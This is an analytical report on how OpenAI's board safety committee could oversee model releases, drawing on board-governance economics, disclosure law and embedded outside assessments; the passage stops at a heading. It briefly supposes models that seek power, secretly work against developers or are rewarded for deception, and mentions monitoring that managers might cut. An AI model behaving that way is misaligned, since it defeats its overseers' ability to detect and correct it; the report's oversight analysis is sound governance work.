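OpenAI's SSC has a written right to halt a release but only a short public record of using it. Two economic theories help explain when such a right changes a company's behavior. In both, a board depends on managers for information, and giving it more power or independence can leave it knowing less.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

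Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a superior and a subordinate who have to choose one project from several that look identical at first. A board and its management are among their examples. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability E, management does so with probability e, and each can improve its chances by working harder. If the board has the final say, its expected payoff is

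$$u = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

B is the board's payoff from its favorite project, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that payoff it can expect from management's favorite. The cost of the board's effort is g(E). The first term covers decisions that the board understands, where it picks its own favorite. The second covers decisions that only management understands. There the board accepts management's proposal, because choosing without information would probably be worse, so management has real authority even though the board keeps formal authority.

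Suppose the board understands 20% of decisions and management understands 90%. The board makes 20% of the decisions itself and accepts management's choice in another 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to propose anything.

This result assumes that management's favorite project is never worse for the board than doing nothing, but launching a dangerous model could be much worse. Aghion and Tirole cover this case in a footnote. If one project is harmful and management can prove which one, the board can refuse to approve anything until management has ruled it out. So a safety committee that understands little can still use its power if it treats missing evidence as a reason to wait. But this argument applies only to facts the board can verify, and it is harder to prove that a model is safe than that a factory is profitable.

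A committee with authority over releases may also hear less from managers than an advisory panel would. In the model, managers whom the board can overrule share what they know only if they expect the board's choice to suit them fairly well. If the two sides want very different things, managers share less than they would if the decision were theirs.

### Why a chief executive may tell an independent board less

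*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also makes it easier for the board to step in and choose a different project. More independent boards step in more, and beyond a certain level of independence the chief executive stops sharing information. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board that monitors less but gets more information.

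This argument against independence applies only where the same people advise and monitor. Adams and Ferreira find that the conflict disappears under the two-board system of some European countries, where one board advises and another supervises. They suggest that US and UK audit committees partly separate the roles in a similar way. A safety committee could do so too, which would make it safe for the chief executive to talk to the advisers but give no new reason to confide in the supervisors. At OpenAI, the SSC's chair has a right to whatever the company's directors receive, so a chief executive wary of the committee might tell those directors less as well.

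Adams and Ferreira doubt that a board can stop a chief executive from hiding information by threatening punishment, because part-time directors may not know what information they need. A safety committee can partly solve this problem by listing what it must always receive, such as the results of every test that staff ran and the reasons for every test they canceled.

Directors may also be reluctant to vote against a chief executive. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who wrote in 2002 that a formal vote to overrule one is "tantamount to firing the CEO". If a committee delayed launches fairly often, for ordinary reasons such as an unfinished test, each delay would be less of a judgment on the chief executive.

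Neither paper measures how much real executives withhold. Requiring independent directors reduced earnings management only at companies that outsiders could easily learn about. This fits both theories, but there are other possible explanations.

### An invented example

Suppose one new model in ten has a serious fault. The company's tests flag 80% of faulty models and, by mistake, 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, so the tests flag 80 faulty models and 90 sound ones. The chance that a flagged model is faulty is

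$$\frac{80}{80+90} \approx 47\%$$

The committee delays a launch when it thinks a fault is at least 20% likely, so it delays every flagged model and catches 80 of the 100 faulty ones. More than half of its delays hold up a sound model, but the 20% threshold still makes sense if launching a faulty model is four times as bad as needlessly delaying a sound one. At a 20% chance of a fault, launching and delaying then have the same expected harm (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1).

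The table shows what happens when one thing at a time goes wrong.

| Situation | Chance of a fault after a flag | Faulty models delayed (of 100) | Sound models delayed (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 47% | 80 | 90 |
| Management passes on half the flags | 47% | 40 | 45 |
| The committee reads reports poorly | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial ties raise the threshold to 60% | 47% | 0 | 0 |
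| Management obeys half the delays | 47% | 40 | 45 |

When management holds back half the flags, the committee cannot easily notice. The chance that a model reaching the committee without a flag is faulty rises from 2.4% to 6.6%, which is still far below 20%.

A committee that reads reports poorly sees a problem in 55% of faulty models and 35% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 models are faulty, it would flag 370, and only 55 of those (15%) would have a fault. Members who know that most of their flags are wrong would never delay a launch. Members who don't know this would delay all 370 launches, 315 of them needlessly, and managers would soon stop taking them seriously.

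Members with commercial ties may understand the evidence perfectly. But they vote to delay only when they think a launch is at least 60% likely to be faulty, which means they treat a needless delay as 1.5 times as bad as a faulty launch.

These weaknesses can compound. If management passes on half the flags and obeys half the resulting delays, the committee stops only 20 of the 100 faulty models. Fixing one weakness may achieve nothing while another remains, since passing on every flag wouldn't help a committee that can't understand them. The numbers are invented to illustrate how the conditions interact, and they don't measure how much each one matters in practice.

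### Four requirements that a committee could fail

The requirements below are more specific than "independent" or "expert", which are easy to write into a charter, so a company can check whether its committee meets them.

| Condition | Requirement | Test | Audit evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from revenue and the chief executive | No member has worked for the company in the past five years or owns shares in it, or in a large customer or supplier. The chief executive has no say in who joins or stays. | List each member's jobs, holdings and social ties, and who proposed them | Mixed |
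| Expertise in model evaluation | At least two members have designed or run safety tests of frontier models. | Show members reports on 20 models with planted faults and 20 without, and count their correct answers | Mixed |
| Direct access to raw results and staff | Members can open raw test results and talk to any tester without a manager's permission. | Pick past warnings at random from the testers' records and check how many reached the committee, and when | Mixed |
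| Power to make a delay hold | Management can't launch during a delay, end it, remove members or dismiss the head of testing without the committee's consent. | Ask staff to attempt a mock launch without approval | Weak |

The tests of expertise and access estimate the numbers in the example. A committee that recognizes 11 of the 20 faulty models and wrongly objects to 7 of the 20 sound ones matches the poor reader in the table. Requiring two experts makes it harder for everyone to rely on one person who isn't really checking.

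A "strong" grade would need several studies that separate cause from correlation and agree. "Mixed" means the studies disagree, or find a benefit only at some companies. "Weak" means there are only a few correlations, or evidence about something loosely similar. None of the four conditions meets the standard for "strong". In a survey of the field, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach argue that many studies of boards describe how companies choose directors as much as what the directors achieve.

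The evidence on independence is rated "mixed" because rules that forced companies to appoint independent directors helped only some of those companies. There is less evidence on members' financial interests, and the findings conflict. Dozens of studies find that expertise helps, but the pooled effects are tiny, and the main studies of rule changes tested independence instead.

The grade for access is generous, because the studies measured what outsiders could learn about a company instead of what its directors were told.

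The evidence that a committee needs power is the weakest, because the studies are mostly correlational and none covers a committee with the right to stop a release. But the argument for power is the simplest, because without it management can ignore the committee and launch on schedule. A company that could fix only one thing should probably still start with the committee's power.

### Approval or objection

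A safety committee can work under an approval rule, where a launch waits until the committee says yes, or an objection rule, where the launch goes ahead unless the committee says no. The same members could get quite different results under the two rules, because a committee that is told nothing about a launch blocks it under the approval rule but permits it under the objection rule.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes an objection rule. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to launch. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's later agreement with California refers to an approval right, so current practice may be stricter.

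In the example, management could get around an objection rule by keeping quiet about half the flags. To hide them under an approval rule, it would have to submit a report that omitted them. Some managers who would stay silent wouldn't submit such a report, and the report would leave a record that someone could later compare with the testers' records.

Objecting after a launch is even harder. Aghion and Tirole consider a case where the subordinate starts a project without permission and the superior can stop it later, but stopping it does some harm. The superior then intervenes only when the expected loss from continuing is larger than that harm. If the disruption of withdrawing a model from customers raises the committee's threshold from 20% to 60%, a flag that would have delayed the launch is no longer enough to reverse it.

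An approval rule also has drawbacks, because the committee has to examine every launch. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior ends up endorsing proposals they haven't had time to study. An objection rule lets members concentrate on the launches that worry them.

A sensible compromise would require approval for every new frontier model and for any large change in what an existing model can do or access, and let small updates go ahead unless the committee objects. The committee should decide which launches count as small. Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India shows how easily a launch can escape review if the people running it classify it themselves. OpenAI's framework leaves unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leaders.

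### Staff and internal auditors

Part-time directors can't read thousands of test transcripts, but their committee could hire two or three full-time researchers to rerun a few important tests and attend the testing team's meetings. Only the committee would control these researchers' pay and jobs. Relying on the company's own team is risky even if the team is excellent, because management can reorganize it. If the committee had its own staff, the dispute Constantin describes over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team would matter less to it.

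Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that internal auditors evaluate how well a developer manages its risks and report to the board instead of senior managers. Most listed companies divide risk management into three "lines". The first line makes the product and manages its risks, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, checks both. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a risk is low, and the head of internal audit would then say how far to trust the method behind that estimate.

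Schuett suggests that internal auditors at an AI company could look for dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for and challenge biased readings of test results. They could also use interviews and documents to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. In the invented example, they would estimate how reliable the tests are and how many flags get through. The committee would still make the decision.

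Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, that few people know both auditing and AI, and that there was no established method for such audits. The audits would also slow the company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Schuett sees such a delay as good for society and possibly for the company. Managers may disagree, which is a good reason for the committee to control the job and budget of the head of internal audit.

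Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare what these auditors could examine:

- **Models.** These audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, can hold up releases and go out of date quickly.
- **Surrounding systems**, such as access controls and monitoring. These change more slowly, and auditors can usually check them without holding up a launch.
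- **Governance**, including whether warnings reach the board and who can override a decision. These audits are the cheapest, and their results stay valid longest.

A new committee should probably start with governance, because it could learn fairly soon whether it is hearing about problems at all. Gomez and colleagues also see advantages in combining an in-house head of audit with outside specialists, since the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive information without relying entirely on its own employees.

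### People who report problems

Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to launch anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal auditors could take the engineer's report in confidence and bring it to the board. The engineer would then not have to go to the press, which could be dangerous if the published details helped someone misuse the model.

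OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate them. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. This lets a tester check whether a warning made it into the official account. But the framework doesn't say that employees' reports go to the SSC, whereas US law requires audit committees to have their own complaints channel.

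A safety committee should also have a channel for employee complaints, and the company should tell it before dismissing a tester. The committee could then put the dismissal on hold for, say, two weeks while it looks into the reasons. Some employees might file a complaint just to save their jobs, but the hold would only briefly delay the dismissal of anyone who had broken the rules.

### Time to review

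In Aghion and Tirole's model, the more urgent a decision is, the less the superior checks and the more likely they are to accept the subordinate's proposal. They note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. They also suggest, without modelling this formally, that subordinates may gain by delaying a proposal their superior would dislike. A late file could therefore be a warning sign in itself.

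A simple protection is a review period of ten working days that starts only when the committee has the complete file and restarts if the model changes significantly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so two weeks would take up about 13% of the cycle. But OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with an update the next month. At that speed, members would have to follow the testing as it happens. The company can check whether members have enough time by recording how many days before the planned launch they receive the complete file.

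### Where the comparison with audit committees fails

**Standards.** OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but lets the company decide what is sufficient. The company can also change its rules. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced new safeguards after the company found that Astra might be Critical. Some of Astra's training continued under those safeguards, while much other work stayed paused. This may have been reasonable, but no company can rewrite accounting standards during an audit. A committee could at least insist that the company not loosen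 any threshold for a model already in testing.

Accounting researchers could study hundreds of restatements, but researchers studying AI safety committees have few failures to learn from. To measure the 80% detection rate in the example to within 10 percentage points, they would need about 60 faulty models. If one model in ten is faulty, that would take about 600 launches, or 180 years at one launch every 110 days. Planting faults in test models is much faster, but nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble real ones.

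A competitor's launch can affect whether a safety committee should delay a model, because much of the harm may happen anyway. Audit committees don't face this problem, since one company's false accounts don't make it safer for another to falsify its own. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

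Managers could easily push this argument too far. In the example, the committee should keep delaying flagged models unless the competitor's launch has made a faulty launch by the company at least 70% less harmful. Competitors also don't always rush. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes a wider industry effort to slow work on more autonomous systems until safeguards improve.

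**Harm before launch.** A model can do a lot of damage before it is released, as happened to Hugging Face, whereas draft accounts can do little while they stay in the finance department. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behavior, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious problem within another 30 minutes. A board committee can't act that fast, but it can approve the rules in advance and require its consent before the company starts to use a powerful model internally or resumes work after a serious incident. Whether to restart the large training runs that OpenAI delayed after the Hugging Face incident would have been a natural decision for the committee.

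The committee should also know how much computing power the safeguards use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power an activity uses. Managers who are short of computing power will be tempted to cut the monitoring.

### Whether a committee matters without regulation

Most of these requirements arguably depend on the company's goodwill. A company that writes a strong charter can usually amend it, or replace committee members with more agreeable ones when their terms end. Congress had to pass a law to give audit committees control over the auditor, and the FAA capped Boeing's production after the door-plug blowout. Schuett, who favors internal audit, also thinks that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary. OpenAI itself says that policymakers are running out of time to establish durable safeguards.

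A committee can delay only its own company's models. Christiano believes reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. But he argues that developers can improve matters a lot on their own by strengthening safeguards, slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about risks and working towards common standards.

Companies would still need safety committees if regulators oversaw them, because regulators also depend on what people in the company tell them. The FAA was already regulating Boeing when the door plug blew off. The experience of banks that had to set up risk committees after 2010 suggests that a law requiring a committee is not enough either. A more useful law would guarantee the committee access to raw results, protect the testers and stop management from overriding a delay.

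The disagreement is partly about how long a delay has to last. A committee that meets the four requirements could probably get a few more weeks of testing without help from regulators. If a model needed another year of work, the company could lose customers and investors to competitors that had already launched, and pressure to replace the committee would grow. Few boards would support a delay that long unless the law made their competitors wait too.

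## How outsiders could check

Outsiders may struggle to tell a safety committee that can delay a launch from one that exists for show, because both may publish the same charter and equally impressive member lists. Investors have long had the same problem with audit committees, and the SEC has responded mainly by making companies disclose more about them.

### What listed companies disclose

In its yearly proxy statement, a listed US company must name the members of its audit committee and say whether each is independent. It must identify the committee's financial expert or explain why there is none, say how often the committee met, and name any director who missed more than a quarter of their meetings. It must also tell shareholders where to find the committee's charter, list the fees it paid the auditor, and include the committee's short annual report.

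Nearly everything disclosed about an audit committee describes who is on it and the procedures it followed. A shareholder can learn that the committee met nine times, but not that it spent one of those meetings arguing about a December 30 sale. The committee's annual report is mostly a list of steps the SEC prescribes, so a diligent committee and a ceremonial one can publish almost identical reports.

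Joseph Carcello, Dana Hermanson and Terry Neal compared audit committees' charters with their annual reports soon after the SEC began requiring them, in *Disclosures in Audit Committee Charters and Reports* (2002). Companies generally made the required disclosures, but the charters listed many duties that the reports didn't mention. Some committees may have neglected those duties, while others may have left them out of the reports on legal advice. In 2015 the SEC asked whether it should require more disclosure, such as an account of how the committee judged the auditor's work, but no rule followed. Some large companies now volunteer this information, though presumably those with favorable information are the most willing to do so.

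### Fuller reports in the United Kingdom

Since 2012, the UK's corporate governance code has required audit committees to describe the significant issues they considered in the accounts and how they dealt with them, unless the company explains why they haven't. At about the same time, UK auditors had to start describing the main risks they found in each audit.

Researchers disagree about the effects of the UK's expanded auditor's reports. *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* (2019), by Lauren Reid, Carcello and two co-authors, found smaller abnormal accruals after the change and no detectable rise in audit fees. *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (2018), by Elizabeth Gutierrez and colleagues, found no significant effect on audit quality, fees or investors' reactions. Clive Lennox, Jaime Schmidt and Anne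 Thompson concluded in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* that the auditors described real risks but investors already knew about most of them, which may explain the lack of reaction.

All three papers mainly study the auditor's report. The audit committee's report changed at nearly the same time, so the papers can't show what effect that change had. If Reid's result is right, fuller reports may improve a company's accounts even when readers learn little from the reports, because people who must explain a decision in public have a reason to make it carefully. Outsiders know much less about an unreleased AI model than investors know about a listed company, so they could learn something new from even a short description of what a safety committee asked for.

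### Directors who leave early

Outsiders can sometimes learn more from a director's resignation than from a report, though most departing directors give a bland reason. When a director of a listed US company resigns because of a disagreement over how it is run, the company must describe the disagreement within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it.

A director's unexpected departure can be a warning sign. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz found in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017) that companies were more likely to restate their accounts or face shareholder lawsuits after an independent director left unexpectedly. In *Go before the whistle blows* (2017), Yanmin Gao and colleagues reported a similar pattern of outside directors leaving before a fraud became public. These directors may have known about the problems,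 or they may have expected a struggling company to mean more work and less prestige. Most directors who leave have ordinary reasons, so a single departure is weak evidence.

OpenAI's shares aren't publicly traded, so it doesn't have to explain why a member of its SSC leaves. Departures of senior safety staff are easier to notice but just as hard to interpret. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's then head of safety systems announced a departure days before the Hugging Face attack. The timing looks suggestive but could easily be a coincidence.

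### Charters and the unpublished contract

OpenAI could easily release some of the most useful evidence. The contract that gives the SSC its approval right would show whether the committee works under an approval rule or an objection rule. Not For Private Gain also wants to see the Foundation board's written resolution defining the committee's authority. The coalition notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders don't know what the committee has a right to approve.

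Published policies can be out of date. Not For Private Gain reports that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised its April 2025 Preparedness Framework to include the committee's power to require safeguards. Someone relying on the framework would underestimate the committee's formal authority.

Even an up-to-date contract would show only what the committee is allowed to do. Outsiders would also need to know which launches it reviewed. OpenAI disclosed this in 2024 for an earlier model, o1, when it said that the SSC and the full board had reviewed the model's safety assessment. A similar sentence in the GPT-6 Astra system card would have shown whether the committee reviewed that launch.

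### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices they use to carry it out. When they launch a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

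A company can comply with the law without having a safety committee or mentioning one. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed its committee had approved a dangerous model could therefore be breaking the law, and it would take less legal risk by saying nothing about the committee.

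OpenAI uses a separate document to comply, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It says that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it documents why it accepts the risk of the models it does deploy. These justifications would be good evidence of what the SSC could have known, but outsiders would need to see them and know whether the committee received them.

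In May 2026, OpenAI published the document that it filed under SB 53, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain calls the filed document a watered-down version of the framework. For example, the framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the filed document says only that OpenAI "may" seek their input. SB 53 penalizes OpenAI for breaking the filed document, so a promise that appears only in the framework is harder to enforce. The filed document also mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, with some exceptions for internal use, but most of the damage at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

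New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the version she agreed on with legislators takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so these requirements could change.

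Both states will receive more information than the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. There is good reason to withhold a description of how to attack a company's systems, but much less reason to withhold the number of times a committee met.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to calling for a safety committee. Under its safety chapter, companies should have a board or another suitable independent body oversee severe risks, and should give the people responsible for those risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. If European officials checked these resources carefully, they could learn whether the SSC has any full-time staff.

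Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models. Companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. The public gets summaries at most, and OpenAI's summary is the same *Frontier Governance Framework* that it uses in California. European officials may therefore know much about a company's safety committee that outsiders can't confirm.

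### Attorneys general, share offerings and courts

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can investigate whether OpenAI is keeping its agreements with them, but nothing obliges them to publish what they find. The agreements also require OpenAI Group PBC to publish a yearly report on its progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to say, with specific numbers, when the SSC delayed models, how it heard about safety incidents and what resources it has. Those details would answer many of the questions here, but the company would be reporting on itself.

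The coalition also cites reports that OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. A company going public must file a document that describes its main risks and its significant dealings with its directors, along with its important contracts. Investors can sue if the document contains a material misstatement. OpenAI might have to file the contract behind the SSC's approval right, perhaps with some passages removed. The company would also find it hard to avoid telling investors that a nonprofit's committee can stop its products.

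Lawyers list even unlikely risks, so a warning that the committee could delay a launch wouldn't show that it ever would. The rules on audit committee disclosure also wouldn't cover the SSC, because it belongs to the Foundation, not the company selling the shares. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee's contractual rights would survive the share sale at all.

The Foundation must also file a public tax return every year. The return lists directors and some of their business dealings with the charity, but it doesn't cover individual launches and can arrive most of a year late.

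Lawsuits can uncover information that no company would volunteer. The best public evidence of the SSC's delays is still Kolter's sworn testimony in the Musk case. Shareholders suing Boeing based their first case on internal documents obtained under a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect some company records. Investors in OpenAI Group PBC have a similar right if they have a proper purpose, but the committee's minutes belong to the Foundation, which has no shareholders. Lawyers also ask about what helps their client, which may have little to do with whether a committee works.

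### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to someone at the company who has the power to address it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

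The quarterly requirement could help the SSC. The law refers to the developer's own directors, but Kolter, the committee's chair, is entitled to the safety information they receive, so the reports should reach him. But a quarter is a long time to wait when new models can come out a month apart.

A whistleblower can reveal things that no document mentions, such as a test that managers canceled. But whistleblowers see only part of the company, may have a grievance, and usually can't prove a claim without taking confidential files. The law also leaves out employees whose jobs don't involve these risks, even if they see something alarming.

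### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

An outside assessor working inside the company can check some claims that a reader of its documents can't. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations for a pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible choices but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

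| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures its tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
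| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce's assessors can see much more than an ordinary outside tester. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the models' unedited reasoning, and many records of earlier training and tests. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

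Conversations with staff are more restricted. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. An assessor who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning would probably learn more from an unplanned conversation than from a file the company selected.

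OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to discuss the work's limits an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also lets the company refuse to confirm something true, though Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined.

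Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't see its findings about the kind of model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's rules for the pilot cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power and workspace and must approve the staff who take part. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The reported refusal suggests some independence, and Goodfire's help for OpenAI's researchers could make models safer, but an outsider should give more weight to an assessor whose main audience is the public.

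If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact there. It can then escalate to executives and the SSC and, if that fails, raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

So at least one assessor can report directly to the committee rather than through managers. Unlike a company's outside auditor, Transluce negotiated its terms with the company instead of the committee. The SSC could partly fix this by choosing the next assessors and deciding what they examine.

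When Transluce delivers its findings, outsiders will know that the committee has received a specific report, which may include a warning. If a model later fails in a way the report described, they can ask what the committee did about the report, which they can't do for the Hugging Face attack.

The pilot has already produced a dispute over scope. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on December 4 that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization. The two sides may have read the same agreement differently, and outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the text. The SSC could resolve this kind of dispute, and a public account of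 how it did so would be better evidence of its authority than another description of its powers.

All four assessments are mainly about models, training and tests. They could show that OpenAI's evidence is poor without showing whether the committee noticed.

### Proposals for independent audits

Several groups had published proposals before the pilot began, and many of them deal with problems familiar from financial auditing.

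AI companies usually choose their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. This would weaken evaluators' incentive to please the company, though the new body would need money and protection from political pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would let companies keep choosing their evaluators but bar those evaluators from having other significant business with the company or accepting payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators would also keep full editorial control, and companies would bring in several organizations and let them publish their disagreements.

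Timing outside checks is harder for AI than for financial accounts. An annual audit of an AI company could be out of date before anyone read it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least once a quarter, and clear routes for escalating a concern, but even a quarterly report might appear after the launch it was about. The principles OpenAI published in September ask for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but if the model is about to launch, the assessor should give the finding to the safety committee at once and to the public later.

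Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims, such as that a model's training didn't reward it for deceiving its developers. An assessor could use the same method to test a claim about the committee, such as that it receives the testing team's warnings before a launch. The assessor would need access to emails and minutes, but the report wouldn't have to include secret technical details. The paper also warns that assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions about models.

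So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves how much outside assessment to accept. That could change, since the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills and executive actions as well as industry plans. Lawmakers could usefully require an assessor to report on the committee as well as the models.

### What a record of delays can show

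Suppose a working committee delays 20% of the releases it reviews, while a nominal one delays 2%, perhaps because management occasionally asks it to. If a committee has reviewed n releases and delayed d of them, the evidence favors the working committee by

$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.02}\right)^{d}\left(\frac{0.80}{0.98}\right)^{n-d}$$

to 1. Each delay multiplies the odds by 10, because a working committee is ten times as likely to impose one. Each release that goes ahead on time reduces the odds by about 18%. The calculation treats the releases as independent of one another.

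| Record | Chance if the committee works | Chance if it is nominal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 delays in 12 releases | 28% | 2.2% | Favors a working committee by about 13 to 1 |
| 2 delays in 25 releases | 7.1% | 7.5% | Almost no evidence either way |
| 2 delays in 60 releases | 0.017% | 22% | Favors a nominal committee by about 1,300 to 1 |

Someone who initially thought a committee was equally likely to be working or nominal would be 93% confident that it was working after two delays in 12 releases. After two delays in 60 releases, they would be almost certain that it was nominal. Kolter testified that there had been two formal requests for a delay but didn't say how many releases the committee had reviewed, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to OpenAI's record.

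Outsiders would also need to define a delay consistently, because counting launches held up by the committee's requests for information could make the committee look much more active.

The strength of the result depends heavily on the assumed rates. If a working committee delays only 5% of releases, the odds fall from 1,300 to 1 to about even, because two delays in 60 are about equally likely under either kind of committee. Nobody knows the right rate for a good safety committee, and it probably varies with how carefully the company prepares its models.

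A committee can also delay few models because it is powerful. Suppose a company develops 100 models, and a good committee would delay 20 of them. Managers know this, so they hold back 18 of the 20 themselves and keep working on them. The committee reviews the other 82 models and delays two, or 2.4%. Its record looks almost exactly like that of a nominal committee, even though it has affected all 20 weak models. Managers with high standards of their own would produce the same record without the committee's influence, as may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

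To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how many models management held back before review, and why. Emails showing that managers expected the committee to object would be good evidence of its influence. If management suddenly submitted more weak models after the committee lost a respected member, that would also suggest influence, though it might take years to see.

Once a year, a company could report how many launches the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long, and how many management withdrew before the committee decided. Most of these totals would not reveal product plans, so confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold them than to withhold the details of a single delay. An independent assessor should check the totals, because a company could inflate the number of delays by submitting unfinished products it did not intend to launch on time.

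### What to check for each requirement

The third column describes what the public could see about OpenAI's SSC in early December 2026.

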